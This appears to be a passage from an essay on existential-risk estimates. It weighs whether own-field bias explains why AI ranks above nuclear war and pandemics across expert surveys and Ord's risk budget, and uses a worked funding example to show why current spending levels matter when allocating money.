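The conference participants rated the risk from AI at 2.5 times the risk from pandemics and 5 times the risk from nuclear war. In the tournament, where specialists each rated their own hazard, the ratios were 3 and 5.5. If AI specialists exaggerated their hazard much more than other specialists did, AI's lead should have been clearly larger in the tournament. The superforecasters also rated extinction from AI about 5 times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons.

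This is moderately good evidence that own-field bias does not explain AI's lead over nuclear war. It would be stronger if the groups were independent, but people who choose to attend a conference on catastrophe tend to be worried already, and some of the tournament's participants had read the earlier estimates.

Ord's budget is unusual. He puts AI at 100 times nuclear war, although Hadshar writes that he and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between the hazards. His figures for AI and pandemics are both about 3.3 times the specialists', while his figure for nuclear war is less than a fifth of theirs. Some of the difference comes from definitions, because Ord would count an AI that took permanent control without killing everyone, and the tournament would not. Still, Ord clearly did not just copy each field's estimate of its own risk.

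A generalist can absorb a field's bias in other ways. Ord worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom founded, where AI was a central concern, and he had to learn about each hazard from people who study it. If AI specialists had persuaded him more effectively than nuclear specialists had, his own risk budget would include their bias.

A mixed panel protects against own-field bias only if no field dominates it. Among the tournament's 80 experts, 32 specialized in AI and 12 in nuclear weapons. Suppose every specialist gave their own hazard a higher figure than any expert outside their field did. The panel's median for AI would then be at the 83rd percentile of the outside experts' answers, while its median for nuclear weapons would be at only the 59th. The panel would therefore overstate AI risk more, even though both groups of specialists behaved the same way.

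Nanotechnology weapons, a speculative hazard, tied with AI for first in the 2008 budget. Twelve years later, Ord put nanotechnology and all other human-made hazards he didn't list separately at 2% combined. An optimizer's curse would produce falls like this, but AI rose, so the comparison doesn't show which change is typical.

Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong were more cautious in estimating AI risk in a 2015 report on threats to civilization. Aird lists their estimates for the next hundred years as 0.005% for nuclear war, 0.01% for climate change and 0.0001% for synthetic biology, but for AI they gave a range of 0 to 10%. AI could therefore come first or last in their budget. Most readers would find such a wide range unhelpful, though it may describe the state of knowledge better than a single number.

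### From ranks to money

The most likely hazard is not always the best one to spend money on. In the tournament's allocation questions, even the superforecasters usually gave AI the largest share, although they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely to cause a catastrophe.

Their one exception, in the final survey, was the $50 billion question, which asked them to start from zero instead of adding to existing spending. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters considered AI underfunded but still thought it should receive less in total than nuclear risk. Both groups gave AI a lower percentage on that question than on any other, in both surveys, which fits this explanation.

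An invented example shows why present spending matters. Suppose nuclear war has a 4% risk and $1 billion of yearly funding, AI has a 2% risk and $100 million, and doubling the funding for either would cut its risk by a tenth. An extra $1 billion would then lower the risk of nuclear war by 0.4 percentage points, and an extra $100 million would lower the risk from AI by 0.2 points. Each extra dollar therefore reduces risk five times as much when spent on AI, although AI is the smaller risk.

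In this example, a critic who wanted to move the next dollar from AI to nuclear war would have to show that people overrate AI risk at least five times as much as nuclear risk. That is a larger difference than the tournament's gap ratios suggest for either outcome. The critic could also argue that extra money would do little to make AI safer, in which case the size of the risk would hardly matter.

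A bias that all fields share would affect how much to spend on extinction risk overall, but not how to divide that money among the risks. If every estimate is ten times too high, a foundation that funds only work on extinction risk should divide its money as before. But a government choosing between that work and hospitals might reasonably choose hospitals, because each dollar spent on extinction risk would prevent only a tenth as much expected harm as the government had thought.
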